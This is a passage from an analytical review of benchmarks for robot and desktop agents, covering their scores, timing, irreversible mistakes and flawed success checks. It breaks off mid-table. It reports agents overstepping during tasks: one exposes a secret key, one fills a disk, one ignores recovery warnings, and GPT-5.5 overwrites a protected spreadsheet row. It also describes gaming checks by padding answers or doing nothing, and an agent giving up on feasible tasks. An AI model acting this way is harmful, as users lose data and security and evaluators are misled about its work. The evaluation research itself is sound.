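Peng and colleagues object that commands like "look at the apple" and "teleport to the desk" hide skills that a real robot needs. They therefore give the agent in NativeEmbodied eight basic movements in AI2-THOR and let it choose the size of each one, as in `MoveAhead 0.8` or `RotateLeft 30`. The benchmark has 1,085 samples, divided into three whole tasks and four single skills.

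The whole tasks are:

- **Exploration:** look around and answer a question, such as how many ladles are in view in the room.
- **Search:** find an object, approach it and line it up with a crosshair in the centre of the image.
- **Interaction:** put a given object in a given place. For this the agent gets four extra commands, PickUp, PutIn, Open and Close, so the simulator still does the grasping.

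Each single-skill test isolates part of those tasks. In the perception test, the agent describes what is in one image. In the alignment test, it starts near a visible object and only has to turn the camera until the object is centred. In the navigation test, it has to get within a metre of an object that is visible from the start. In the planning test, it uses ready-made navigation commands instead of the basic movements.

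| Test | GPT-4o | Claude 4 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 36.9% | 37.9% | 40.8% | 52.4% |
| Search | 0.7% | 4.6% | 14.4% | 34.6% |
| Interaction | 22.3% | 36.3% | 33.7% | 38.3% |
| Perception (F1 score) | 74.3 | 79.6 | 80.5 | 84.0 |
| Alignment | 7.5% | 39.3% | 45.1% | 64.2% |
| Navigation | 50.0% | 53.5% | 41.7% | 63.2% |
| Planning | 58.5% | 67.9% | 68.4% | 72.5% |

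The F1 score combines the share of the model's descriptions that were correct with how much of the scene they covered. The exploration scores may overstate the models' ability, because the smallest model tested scored 25% on exploration but completed no search or interaction tasks. Some of the exploration answers are probably easy to guess.

GPT-4o almost always failed the alignment test, although it looks like the simplest of these tests. If the 640-pixel-wide image covers 90 degrees horizontally and an object appears 160 pixels right of centre, the agent should turn by arctan(160/320), or about 26.6 degrees. An agent that assumes pixels and degrees are proportional will turn 22.5 degrees and leave the object about 23 pixels from the centre. It has 15 steps, so it can then see the error and turn a little more.

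To find out which skills limited performance on whole tasks, Peng and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet help with one skill at a time. A "LookAt" command that centred the view helped most with search, while teleporting to visible objects and ready-made plans helped with exploration and interaction. Accurate text descriptions of each image made no significant difference, so the model gained more from commands that replaced movements than from better information about what it saw.

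Peng and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus to reason before every action. This improved the models' perception and planning but made them worse at alignment and navigation. The researchers suggest that too much reasoning interferes with simple movements, but a test of two models is weak evidence for that.

### Frontier models in 2026

*Enabling Extensible Embodied Capabilities with Tools* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) reports the same pattern that Yang and colleagues found on EmbodiedBench. Zhou, Wang and colleagues also gave models extra software tools for tasks such as recognising objects and planning.

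| Model | EB-ALFRED | EB-Habitat | EB-Navigation | EB-Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48% | 48% | 46% | 31% |
| GPT-5 | 62% | 57% | 57% | 27% |
| Claude 4.6 | 81% | 67% | 62% | 37% |
| Claude 4.6 with tools | 92% | 77% | 85% | 38% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20% | 23% | 42% | 19% |
| Qwen3-8B with tools | 72% | 39% | 80% | 27% |

GPT-4o scored 8 to 12 percentage points lower in three of the environments than it had in the original paper, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. With tools, the small model Qwen3-8B came close to Claude 4.6 in navigation, which suggests that navigation depended mostly on the tools. The tools helped little with manipulation.

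Newer models have done better with robot arms in other tests. In October, Huang and colleagues tested ten models on tasks from many existing benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra completed 80.3% of the planning tasks and 41.8% of the manipulation tasks, Gemini 4 Argon completed 70.1% and 44.0%, and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 48.4% and 47.8%. On the 40 tasks from ALFRED and its text version, ALFWorld, Gemini 4 Argon completed 30 and GPT-6 Astra completed 29.

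Manipulation scores depend heavily on which tasks a benchmark includes. In *ManipScope* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 185 of 240 attempts at tasks such as lifting a trophy or placing a can on a coaster, well above Gemini 3.8 Flash's 58 successes. Each scene had only five attempts, so scores for single scenes are less reliable than the overall result. A score of 80% on one scene is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between 38% and 96%. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), where models control the robot by writing programs, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 55 of 75 attempts, Claude Opus 5 in 37 and Claude Sonnet 5 in 2.

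VLMs can now both plan chores and move a robot, though fine control is still a weakness. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) reports 92% success at following spoken-style route instructions, but describes the model as struggling to coordinate the fingers of a robot hand when it controls them directly.

### Spatial understanding or output format?

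When a VLM sends a robot hand to the wrong place, it may have misjudged where the apple is. Or it may have located the apple correctly but failed to express the position as seven numbers, which it has probably rarely had to do. Several experiments in 2026 changed one of these factors while keeping the other the same.

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tests different output formats on RoboDojo, a demanding set of robot-arm tasks. GPT-6 Astra completed 9.7% of the tasks by setting joint angles, 15.6% by giving target positions for the hand, and 18.1% by giving a direction and a distance. The output format clearly mattered, since the same model was used throughout, but setting joint angles also requires working out which angles will put the hand in the right place. Even in the best format, more than four-fifths of the attempts failed.

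Berman and colleagues, at Anthropic, kept the same command format but gave the model better information about the scene. In their kitchen tests, models that issued seven-number commands without other help succeeded between 0% and 5.5% of the time. They then added a cursor that the model could move over the hand camera's image to learn what was at a given point and how far away it was. On ten tasks, the cursor raised Claude Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. The model still had to write the same seven numbers, so much of its difficulty must have been in locating things.

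Depth images and object outlines made little difference in the same tests, although they contain similar information. Berman and colleagues think the signal in them was too diffuse. Apparently, even when a model's input contains the distance to a plate, the model can be unable to use it until a tool provides it as a number.

NativeEmbodied also suggests that the action format is only part of the problem. `RotateRight 20` is close to ordinary English, yet in the alignment test most models failed to centre an object that was already in view.

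Huang and colleagues could separate the two kinds of failure more directly, because their agents controlled a robot arm by writing code. Ten models each attempted ten sequences of five goals. In 65 of these 100 attempts, the code failed to run at some point. The models got their code running again in 62 of the 65, but only three of those 62 attempts achieved all five goals. The failed code used up some of their limited turns, which may have prevented a few successes. But 24 of 30 attempts with no such errors also failed to achieve all five goals.

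Both explanations are therefore partly right, but an awkward format accounts for the smaller part of the failures in these tests. The rest may involve more than "spatial understanding". In one of Huang and colleagues' tasks, a DeepSeek model brought the gripper within 2.8 millimetres of the position it had requested above a ball but never grasped the ball. Grasping also requires the agent to judge how the fingers will meet the object and to notice when they have missed.

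### What VLA models add

VLAs should have no trouble with the format, since they learn to output movements from recordings of robots. If the format were the main obstacle, VLAs would be far ahead of VLMs on low-level tasks. Some are far ahead on familiar tasks. On the 40 standard kitchen tasks used by Berman and colleagues, a VLA called MolmoAct did better alone than with any language model supervising it, because the language models sometimes overrode good movements.

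The researchers then made three new tasks in familiar scenes. Although MolmoAct could produce movements fluently, it completed none of these tasks on its own. Several supervising models did better, but only Claude Mythos Preview completed a substantial share.

On RoboDojo, a VLA called π0.5 completed 6.9% of the tasks even after training on that benchmark, less than half of GPT-6 Astra's score with hand positions. When GPT-6 Astra set subgoals and left the movements to π0.5, the pair completed 5.8%. When GPT-6 Astra reviewed π0.5's proposed movements and corrected them before the robot carried them out, the pair completed up to 25.8%. The models seem to have complemented each other only when GPT-6 Astra could intervene in the movements.

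Which kind of model does better also depends on the task. *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) includes a task much like the one with the bin, in which the robot puts an apple in a fruit bowl. GPT-6 Astra scored 90 on it and π0.5 scored 25. On installing a gear, which requires high precision, GPT-6 Astra scored 15 and π0.5 scored 10, while the best systems trained for robot control scored 50.

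VLAs and VLMs are difficult to compare fairly. A VLA that outputs arm movements can't take a test like EB-ALFRED, where the answer is the name of a skill. On low-level tests, VLAs have usually trained on demonstrations of the same tasks, while VLMs often see none. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, the model studied RoboDojo's training demonstrations and wrote notes and helper programs for itself. Its score with hand positions rose from 15.6% to 29.7%, and to 54.2% when it also corrected π0.5's movements. In the main evaluation, which combined such notes with up to ten times the usual number of steps, it reached 81.9%.

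## Time, task length and mistakes that cannot be undone

Step limits, such as the extended one that GPT-6 Astra had on RoboDojo, count an agent's actions but not the time it spends thinking between them. In most web benchmarks and most 3D simulators, thinking longer carries no penalty because nothing relevant changes until the agent acts. OSWorld 2.0 is a partial exception, since some of its tasks change while the agent is working. Mistakes in these environments do no lasting harm, because the tester can restore the whole environment afterwards. With a real robot, the surroundings can change while it thinks, and the tester cannot restore everything after a mistake.

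### Environments that wait

The formal definition behind these benchmarks does not include time. The next state depends only on the current state and the action, so an action has the same result whether the agent takes a tenth of a second or a minute to choose it.

Web benchmarks and simulators usually fit this definition. WebArena's shop runs on a server that keeps running between the agent's actions, but no other customers are using it, so a page looks the same a minute later. A simulator typically computes movement only when it receives a command, advancing by a fraction of a second, returning a new camera image and then stopping. If a mug slips out of the gripper, it can hang in mid-air while the model computes its next action. A real mug would fall from a 90-centimetre counter to the floor in about 0.43 seconds.

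This makes it possible to test slow models on fast robots. Suppose a simulated arm has a control rate of 20 commands per second, so a reach that lasts 10 seconds in simulated time needs 200 commands. A VLM that takes three seconds to produce each command would need ten minutes, but the recording would show a smooth 10-second movement. A real arm would need 60 commands in the time the model took to produce one. A legged robot would need about 250, at the 83 commands per second that Berman and colleagues estimate.

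Some robot policies reduce the delay by producing a short series of movements from a single image. The robot can keep moving while the model computes the next series, but it is acting on an old view.

### Desktops that keep running

OSWorld's virtual machine keeps running between actions, so programs continue to load and files continue to download while the model generates its next action. Xie and colleagues included the WAIT action for this reason. If an agent opens GIMP and the next screenshot still shows the desktop, waiting is safer than clicking on whatever is there.

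A slow program can change while the agent thinks, but thinking longer only helps, since it gives the program more time to respond. The *OSWorld 2.0* harness also pauses for three seconds after every action, which adds up to about 16 minutes over a typical run by Claude Opus 4.7. Even so, 13.9% of the actions in the runs the researchers analysed were waits.

Thinking time causes mistakes when the screen keeps moving. In one task, the agent must choose a suite on a hotel-booking page while a promotional pop-up drifts around. The agent sees the close button in its screenshot and clicks there, but the pop-up has since moved. A click aimed at the centre of a 16-pixel-wide button has 8 pixels to spare on either side, so if five seconds pass between screenshot and click, the agent misses when the pop-up drifts faster than 1.6 pixels per second.

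Six of the 108 tasks have this kind of moving screen. In up to ten others (the categories can overlap), a new email or chat message changes the facts during the task, though the screen may stay still. At least 92 tasks have neither feature, so even in OSWorld 2.0 the environment usually changes only when the agent acts.

### The workflows in OSWorld 2.0

XLANG Lab and its collaborators released the benchmark in June 2026. Its workflows take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes for a task in the original OSWorld, and 69.6% take more than an hour. Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls per task, up from about 30 before. The number also depends on the agent, since GPT-5.5 averaged about 150.

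The designers wanted tasks that are long because their parts depend on one another. To submit an expense claim, for example, the agent reads a policy document, finds receipts in an email account, matches them to bank charges and gets the employee's details from an older report. A new email can then change the claim. If the records conflict, the agent should ask the user, who is simulated by a language model with a limited set of facts about the task.

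According to Epoch AI, each workflow has about 27 weighted checkpoints on average. The binary score is the share of tasks in which every checkpoint passes, and the partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed per task. In the June tests, the models worked from screenshots and had up to 500 steps. Some could also make several tool calls in one step.

| Model | Batched actions | Binary score | Partial score | Steps per task | Cost per task |
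|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes | 20.6% | 54.8% | 103 | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | No | 18.5% | 49.3% | 191 | $76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | 18.2% | 48.9% | 161 | $34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | 13.9% | 49.1% | 318 | $36 |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | 13.0% | 49.5% | 95 | $26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 8.3% | 41.5% | 253 | $22 |
| MiniMax M3 | No | 4.6% | 22.3% | 327 | $2 |
| Kimi 2.6 | No | 4.6% | 22.1% | 179 | $7 |
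| Qwen 3.7-Plus | No | 2.8% | 21.5% | 174 | $4 |

The strongest agents passed about half the checkpoints but rarely finished a whole workflow. GPT-5.5 completed about as many tasks with a limit of 150 steps as with 500.

Longer workflows were harder for the agents. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of the workflows that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of the models compared completed a workflow longer than 163 minutes. But many short tasks were hard too. Of the tasks that people can do in under half an hour, only 11.1% were easy for the agents (an average partial score above 70%), while 44.4% were hard (an average below 30%). These percentages are rough because there aren't many tasks that short. The researchers attributed the difficulty to things people find easy, such as moving pop-ups and checking an edited video.

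### Why the agents failed

According to *OSWorld 2.0*, agents can usually manage the clicks and the code but lose their grip on the task as a whole. Its researchers read through the runs and found five recurring problems:

- Agents missed information, such as a required file format or a message that arrived partway through. When something was missing, they often guessed instead of asking the user.
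- They acted on screenshots that were already out of date.
- They lacked specialist knowledge. In the design program FreeCAD, agents built a support bracket that looked right but had the wrong dimensions.
- They submitted work without checking it, sometimes after noticing a problem.
- They forgot details from early in the task, because they kept them only in their own compressed reasoning.

Two agents failed the same purchase-order task in different ways. While the agent is reading one request, a chat message overrides an earlier rule, and a later correction changes the budget and the permitted vendors. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row. Claude Opus 4.7 relied more on the visible interface and kept the row intact, but missed one of the approvals.

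The agents spent less than 7% of their activity recovering from errors and repairing them, which the researchers see as an obvious area for improvement. The agents left most of the workflows unfinished, so it is unlikely that the figure is low because they had few errors to fix.

The claim that changing information is one of the main obstacles has weaker support. On the ten tasks with new messages, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had partial scores of 45% to 46%, only three or four points below their overall averages. Opus 4.7 scored slightly lower still on tasks that involve precise layouts or media editing.

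### Scores since June

Agents have improved quickly, but developers now report results on different versions of the benchmark. OpenAI gives only partial scores, using the subset of tasks in the August release that work without internet access. Anthropic changed the tasks and the grading for its tests of Claude Fable 5.1. The website Tabbit reproduces Anthropic's results, and Steel.dev collects scores from other developers and from Snorkel AI, which helped create the benchmark.

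| System | Binary score | Partial score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic's modified tasks and grading |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39.6% | 75.4% | From the same Anthropic table |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI's own run |
| Claude Opus 5 | Not given | 70.2% | Offline subset, official settings |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | August release, Meta's own harness |
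| Simular Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | Developer's own run, $15.70 per task |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI's own run |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not given | 72.6% | Offline subset |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not given | 69.2% | Offline subset, best of three runs |

Claude Opus 5's three results span seven points in partial score and eight in binary score, which gives some idea of how much the conditions matter. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra are only about five points apart, so we can't tell from these results which is better.

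Without Anthropic's modifications, the highest binary score in the table is 32.0%, compared with 20.6% in June. That still leaves about two-thirds of the workflows unfinished.

### How long an agent takes

Speed does not raise an agent's score when the environment waits for the agent to act. In 2025, *OSWorld-Human* found that agents could take tens of minutes on desktop tasks that people finish in a few minutes. The agents spent most of that time on calls to large models for planning and reflection. Later steps were also slower, and could take three times as long as early ones.

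OpenAI has since estimated task times using what it calls latency simulations. On the offline part of OSWorld 2.0, it reports that GPT-6 Astra reached its 72.6% partial score at roughly 40 minutes per task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol reached 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes, so Astra scored higher in about 47% less time.

Forty minutes is also less than half the 1.6 hours a person typically needs, whereas the agents of 2025 were much slower than people. The comparison overstates the advantage of GPT-6 Astra, because the human figure is for finished work, while the model still failed more than a quarter of the checkpoints and someone would have to find and fix its mistakes.

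Total time also reveals little about how an agent handles the moving pop-up, which depends on the few seconds between a screenshot and a click. Developers now sell speed separately. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. In an environment that keeps moving, the same model might score higher only because the tester paid for the faster mode.

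### Are household tasks as long?

The BEHAVIOR Challenge has some of the longest household tests, but they averaged only 6.6 minutes in 2025, and the demonstrations for 2026 average about 5.9 minutes. The median OSWorld 2.0 workflow is roughly 15 times as long.

Measured in commands rather than time, the robot's task is longer. At an illustrative 20 commands per second, a robot needs about 7,900 commands for 6.6 minutes, 25 times as many as the tool calls Claude Opus 4.7 made in a typical workflow. The robot has less to remember than the desktop agent, which has to recall a budget rule from an hour ago, but it has to control its arms and wheels the whole time.

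Neither would be likely to succeed if every mistake were fatal. An agent that makes one fatal mistake per 200 actions on average would get through 30 actions safely 86% of the time, 318 actions only 20% of the time, and 7,900 actions almost never. Long tasks are feasible only because most mistakes are small and the agent can correct the ones it notices.

### A closed tab, a sent message and a dropped mug

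An action is reversible if the agent has some series of further actions that restores everything that matters. By this test, both families contain a mixture:

| Action | Can the agent reverse it? | What may stay changed |
|---|---|---|
| Close a browser tab | Usually, by reopening it | Text in an unsaved form |
| Overwrite a spreadsheet cell | Yes, with the undo command | Nothing, if the agent notices before closing the program |
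| Send a message | Rarely | What the recipient now knows or has done |
| Drop an apple | Usually, by picking it up | A bruise, or an apple out of reach under the fridge |
| Drop a glass | Not if it breaks | Broken glass on the floor |
| Slice a loaf | No | The loaf |

Mistakes are easier to undo in software because a computer can restore an earlier state exactly, while a robot that puts an apple back on the counter only gets close to the original position. But restoring the computer doesn't undo effects outside it. Deleting a message from the sent folder doesn't remove it from the recipient's inbox, and closing the banking page doesn't reverse a payment.

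A benchmark can also make an action more final than it would be in real life. In WebShop, choosing Buy ends the run, so the agent can't return a wrong purchase. Conversely, in a simulator that doesn't model breakage, a robot can drop a glass and pick it up intact.

### What a reset hides

After each run, the tester can reload a saved copy of the virtual machine or the simulated room. This lets every agent start from the same state, and an agent in training can fail millions of times without damaging a real kitchen. Resets also let Google report the best of three runs for Gemini 4 Argon, but someone who needs one email sent correctly can't send it three times and keep the best result.

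The reset also undoes any damage. If the scoring script checks only whether the agent finished the job, an agent that causes damage gets the same score as one that doesn't. *OSWorld 2.0* checks for such side effects in some of its tasks. One agent uploaded a project to the code-hosting site GitLab along with a secret access key. Another saw that the computer had about 398 megabytes of free space, downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway and filled the disk. A third repeatedly force-quit LibreOffice and ignored its document recovery warnings.

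On a test machine, restoring a fresh copy fixes a full disk, a lost unsaved document or an exposed key within minutes. On a real machine, the full disk is an annoyance, and the document may be unrecoverable. The exposed key is worse, because anyone who copied it can keep using it until its owner cancels it.

Resetting the environment after every run can distort a ranking of agents. If an agent completes a share p of its tasks and causes serious damage in a share q, its average value per task is p − qH, where H is the number of completed tasks needed to offset one accident. Suppose one agent completes 80% of its tasks and causes damage in 2%, while another completes 70% and causes none. With resets, H is effectively zero and the first agent scores ten points higher. If each accident instead offsets ten completed tasks, the first agent's value falls to 0.60, below the second agent's 0.70.

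## How success is checked

At the end of a run, a program decides whether the agent completed the task. In a simulator, the program can look up the exact position of an object, such as an apple. On a website or desktop, it usually has to rely on an answer, a page's text or a file. WebArena's and OSWorld's checks have often marked correct work as failed and have sometimes passed tasks that agents hadn't completed. In robot benchmarks, the checks may correctly record that the robot finished, but some robots finish by repeating movements they have memorised.

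### Scoring a purchase in WebShop

WebShop's reward is the share of the shopper's requirements that the purchase meets, multiplied by a factor for the type of product:

r = r_type × (|U_att ∩ Y_att| + |U_opt ∩ Y_opt| + 1[price ≤ limit]) / (|U_att| + |U_opt| + 1)

U_att and U_opt are the attributes and options in the instruction, and Y_att and Y_opt are those of the product the agent bought. The price term is 1 if the product's price is within the limit and 0 otherwise. r_type is normally 1 but can fall to 0.1 or 0 if the product is the wrong type. Without r_type, an agent that bought plant-based meat instead of butter could score well because both are non-GMO and come in packs of two.

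One instruction asks for black-and-blue sneakers that are good in the rain, have soft soles and cost less than $90. Suppose the agent buys this pair:

| Requirement | The pair it buys | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Waterproof | Yes | 1 |
| Soft sole | No | 0 |
| Black and blue | Yes | 1 |
| Within $90 | $75 | 1 |

They are sneakers, so r_type is 1 and the reward is 3/4, or 0.75. The purchase raises the average score but doesn't count as a success, which requires a reward of exactly 1. The two measures can differ widely. Yao and colleagues tested a simple rule that used the whole instruction as the search query and bought the first result. It scored 45.6 out of 100 on average but fully satisfied only 9.6% of the instructions.

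To check the formula, the researchers re-scored 200 human purchases by hand and accepted near-synonyms, such as "easy carry" for "lightweight". The average score rose from 74.9 to 76.3 for ordinary workers and from 81.5 to 89.9 for the most skilled. They conclude that the automatic reward is a fairly close lower bound. But re-scoring could only add points, so this test couldn't identify purchases the formula had scored too high.

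### Answers and site state in WebArena

WebArena checks the agent's written answer when the task is to find something out, and the website itself when the task is to change something or reach a page. Zhou and colleagues give these examples:

| Task | What passes |
|---|---|
| Name the customer with the most cancellations | An answer identical to "Samantha Jones" |
| Find the name and email address that go with a phone number | An answer that contains both "Sean Miller" and "sean@gmail.com" |
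| Compare the walking and driving times between two places | An answer that GPT-4 judges equivalent to "walking: 2h58min" and "driving: 21min" |
| Open the merge requests assigned to me | The right page address |
| Post to ask whether I need a car in NYC | A latest post that is in the "nyc" forum and contains "a car in NYC" |

For the last task, a program finds the address of the newest post, opens it, extracts the text and searches for the phrase. Other checks query the site's database or use its programming interface (API). In all of these, the agent can reach the result by any route, but the test of the result itself can be crude. A post that reads "Never bring a car in NYC" would pass the phrase search, while "Do I need a car in New York?" would fail.

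Some tasks are impossible, such as finding a phone number that the shop doesn't list, and the agent should answer "N/A" to these. Zhou and colleagues found that testing this can distort results on the possible tasks. When the prompt told GPT-4 to stop if a task seemed impossible, it recognised 78% of the impossible tasks but also gave up on 55% of the possible ones. Removing that instruction raised its overall score from 11.70% to 14.41%.

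### OSWorld's checking scripts

OSWorld has 134 different evaluation scripts for its 369 tasks. A typical check has three steps:

1. The harness prepares the machine, for example by bringing a window to the front and saving the open file.
2. It retrieves the evidence, such as a spreadsheet, the browser's cookies or the accessibility tree.
3. A script compares the evidence with a rule or a reference file and returns a score, usually 0 or 1 but sometimes a fraction.

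In one task, the agent has to rename a sheet in a workbook and copy it. A script compares the sheets' names and contents with those in a correct version of the file. In another, the agent has to address a draft email to everyone who hasn't paid tuition. The script reads the accessibility tree to check that the right addresses are in the "To" field. A fault in the tree could therefore make an agent fail the check even if the agent works from screenshots.

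The 30 deliberately impossible tasks require only a FAIL command, so an agent that answered FAIL immediately on every task would score 8.1%, more than the 5.26% GPT-4V scored from screenshots in 2024. The problem was worse in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, because so many of the requests were impossible, and beat an agent running on GPT-4o.

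### Goal predicates and partial credit

A simulator usually checks success with a goal predicate, a statement about the scene that is either true or false, such as "the apple is inside the bin". The simulator can test this by comparing the apple's coordinates with the space inside the bin, so it doesn't need to interpret an image.

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines success with a predicate G(s, l), which is 1 if state s satisfies instruction l and 0 otherwise. A run succeeds if G equals 1 at any step up to the time limit, so a robot told to put an apple in a bin succeeds even if it then knocks the apple out. OSWorld checks only the final state, so an agent that fills in a spreadsheet cell correctly and then overwrites it with a wrong value fails.

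For tasks with several goal conditions, a benchmark can give partial credit. If a robot has to slice a potato, heat it and put it on a plate, but drops it on the floor after heating it, it meets two of the three conditions. Its partial score is 67%, while its binary score, which requires all three, is zero. ALFRED reports both kinds of score. OSWorld-Pro uses subgoals and OSWorld 2.0 uses checkpoints in a similar way for desktop tasks.

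Partial scores record progress that a binary score leaves out, but they depend on how the designers divide the task into conditions. If "the fridge is closed" counts as a condition and the fridge starts closed, a robot that never moves gets credit. The conditions may also differ greatly in difficulty, so a score of 67% doesn't necessarily mean that two-thirds of the work is done.

### Scoring a route

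For navigation, researchers often want to know how directly the agent reached its goal as well as whether it arrived. SPL, the measure from the Habitat tests, averages S × l / max(p, l) over all attempts, with S for success, l for the shortest route and p for the distance travelled. Here is an example with four attempts:

| Attempt | Reached the goal? | Shortest route | Distance travelled | Score |
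|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 10 m | 10 m | 1.00 |
| 2 | Yes | 8 m | 16 m | 0.50 |
| 3 | Yes | 6 m | 7.5 m | 0.80 |
| 4 | No | 9 m | 9 m | 0 |

The success rate is 75%, and SPL is 2.3/4, or 0.575. Dividing SPL by the success rate gives the average efficiency of the successful attempts, here 0.77. In the Gibson buildings, this figure was about 0.68 for Habitat's blind agent (0.42/0.62) and 0.89 for the agent with a depth camera (0.79/0.89). The depth camera therefore helped the agent arrive more often and take shorter routes.

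SPL alone can't distinguish failures from inefficient routes. An agent that always arrives but walks twice as far as necessary scores 0.5, and so does one that takes the perfect route half the time and fails otherwise. SPL also measures efficiency only by distance, so spinning on the spot or scraping along a wall doesn't lower the score unless it lengthens the route.

### Exact state, incomplete checks

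A simulator can check success exactly, since it already has to store the position and condition of every object to draw the next image. Websites and desktops also have an exact state, but it is spread across databases, files and running programs that weren't designed for grading tasks. Success on these tasks also often depends on what a piece of text means. A database query can confirm that a post exists, but checking that it asks the right question requires interpreting the text.

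Designers can reduce this difference by building websites specifically for testing. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chung, Byun and colleagues) presents 1,800 tasks on sites that track their own state exactly and report it to the checker, while the agent uses the ordinary interface. The drawback is that these sites have to be built, whereas OSWorld can use existing software.

Even with exact access to the state, a check can miss side effects because it tests only the conditions its designer thought to include. The script for the Amazon cookie task checks only for cookies from amazon.com, so an agent would pass even if it deleted every cookie in the browser and logged the user out of everything. Similarly, a check that "the apple is inside the bin" would pass even if the robot broke a glass on the way.

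In the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, Zhu and colleagues advise designers to check irrelevant parts of the state as well as relevant ones, including files that should stay unchanged. Some OSWorld 2.0 tasks do this. In robotics, *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) examines successful runs for worse behaviour that the success rate may not reflect.

### Faults in OSWorld

Zhu and colleagues distinguish two flaws a benchmark can have. It lacks outcome validity if a passing result doesn't reliably mean that the agent completed the task. It lacks task validity if an agent can complete the task without the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure, or can't complete it despite having that ability.

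OSWorld has had both problems, partly because some of its tasks use live websites. Zhu and colleagues found that website changes had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks, and they estimate that this lowered the agent UI-TARS's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points. Since 13 is 28% of 46, their estimate is also the largest drop the broken tasks could cause. Across all 369 OSWorld tasks, the same drop would be 3.5 points.

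For OSWorld-Verified, released in July 2025, a team of about ten people spent roughly two months fixing about 300 reported problems. XLANG Lab describes several kinds:

- **Changed or blocked websites.** Some sites demanded proof that the visitor was human. Another removed the download button that a task required.
- **Ambiguous instructions.** If an agent has to join two data files, should it keep both header rows?
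- **Unexpected solutions.** The designers had marked one change to the code editor VS Code as impossible, but an agent could make it by installing an extension.
- **Unreliable setup.** One task moved the cursor to the ninth line of a document before the program had finished loading.
- **Over-strict checks.** Some scripts rejected formulas that gave the right result or cells that differed only in a currency sign.

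XLANG Lab mostly changed the scripts rather than the tasks, to keep scores comparable. The new scripts accept several correct answers, tolerate small differences in colour or layout, and often check a page's address instead of its underlying code. The team had spent over 400 hours on checks before the first release, and it concluded that reliable rewards take more human work than it had expected.

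Epoch AI reviewed a version of OSWorld released after these repairs and still found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks. About another 10% depended on live data from the internet, though the two groups may overlap. Some checks were too strict, such as in a task that asks for rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of the month, where the script also requires noon as the pick-up and return time. Others were too lenient. In one task, the user asks the agent to zoom out a little because the spreadsheet cells are too big, and the script accepts any reduction, even from 260% to an unreadable 10%. In another task, the reference answer appears to be wrong, at 24.93 instead of 25.27.

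Epoch AI also found many moderately ambiguous instructions but didn't count them, because its two reviewers often disagreed. One instruction asks the agent to align a text box to the right, which could mean moving the box or the text inside it. Epoch AI suggests that ambiguity affects at most 28% of tasks, since people completed 72%. But people may have completed some ambiguous tasks by guessing the intended meaning, so the share of ambiguous tasks could be higher.

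These faults make high scores hard to interpret. If 10% of the tasks are invalid, an agent that scores 86% might have failed mainly on broken tasks, or it might have passed some of them undeservedly. XLANG Lab has also kept changing the benchmark. Epoch AI found that over 10% of the instructions had changed since the July release, so scores from different months may come from slightly different versions of the test.

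### Audits of WebArena's checkers

WebArena hosts its own websites, so it avoids most of these changes, but its checks have accepted some failed attempts and rejected some successful ones. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could get undeserved credit by padding its answer with irrelevant information, because some checks only look for the right phrase somewhere in the answer. On impossible tasks, the language model that judged answers also accepted an empty reply. They estimate that such faults inflated scores by 1.4% to 5.2%.

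Some reference answers were wrong too. *Surfer 2* (2025) lists corrections made for its own tests, including an order count changed from 24 to 21.

*WebArena Verified* is a more thorough repair, based on an audit of all 812 tasks. It reduced results wrongly marked as failures by about 11% for the one baseline agent tested. According to ServiceNow's documentation, *WebArena-Verified*, the agent now has to submit a structured report stating what kind of task it did, whether it succeeded and what data it found. The checker compares this report with the expected answer, treating "Jan" and "January" as the same. It also examines the recorded requests the browser sent to the website.

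This can catch some incomplete tasks that the original passed. For example, the original could give an agent credit for only opening the right page when the task was to retrieve data. The new version also requires the agent to report that it retrieved data.

However, checking the browser's requests partly tests the method as well as the result, so an agent can complete a task correctly and still fail. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes an agent that creates a forum post through the site's API. The post appears as instructed, but the checker doesn't recognise it because the browser never sent the expected request. The researchers went back to WebArena's original outcome checks for tasks like this. The test sites can also be hard to reproduce. *Web$hell* (2026) left out 23 of the 812 tasks because the copy of Wikipedia they needed could no longer be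 downloaded.

Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, measured how much the original checker still misses. They ran GPT-5.5 on 165 tasks in four set-ups, and people then reviewed every run the checker had marked as a failure. All four set-ups included a memory aid, and two added a written guide to the procedure.

| Set-up | Step limit | Passed by the checker | Passed after human review |
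|---|---|---|---|
| Memory aid | 15 | 49 (29.7%) | 58 (35.2%) |
| Memory aid | 25 | 43 (26.1%) | 57 (34.5%) |
| Memory aid and guide | 15 | 49 (29.7%) | 61 (37.0%) |
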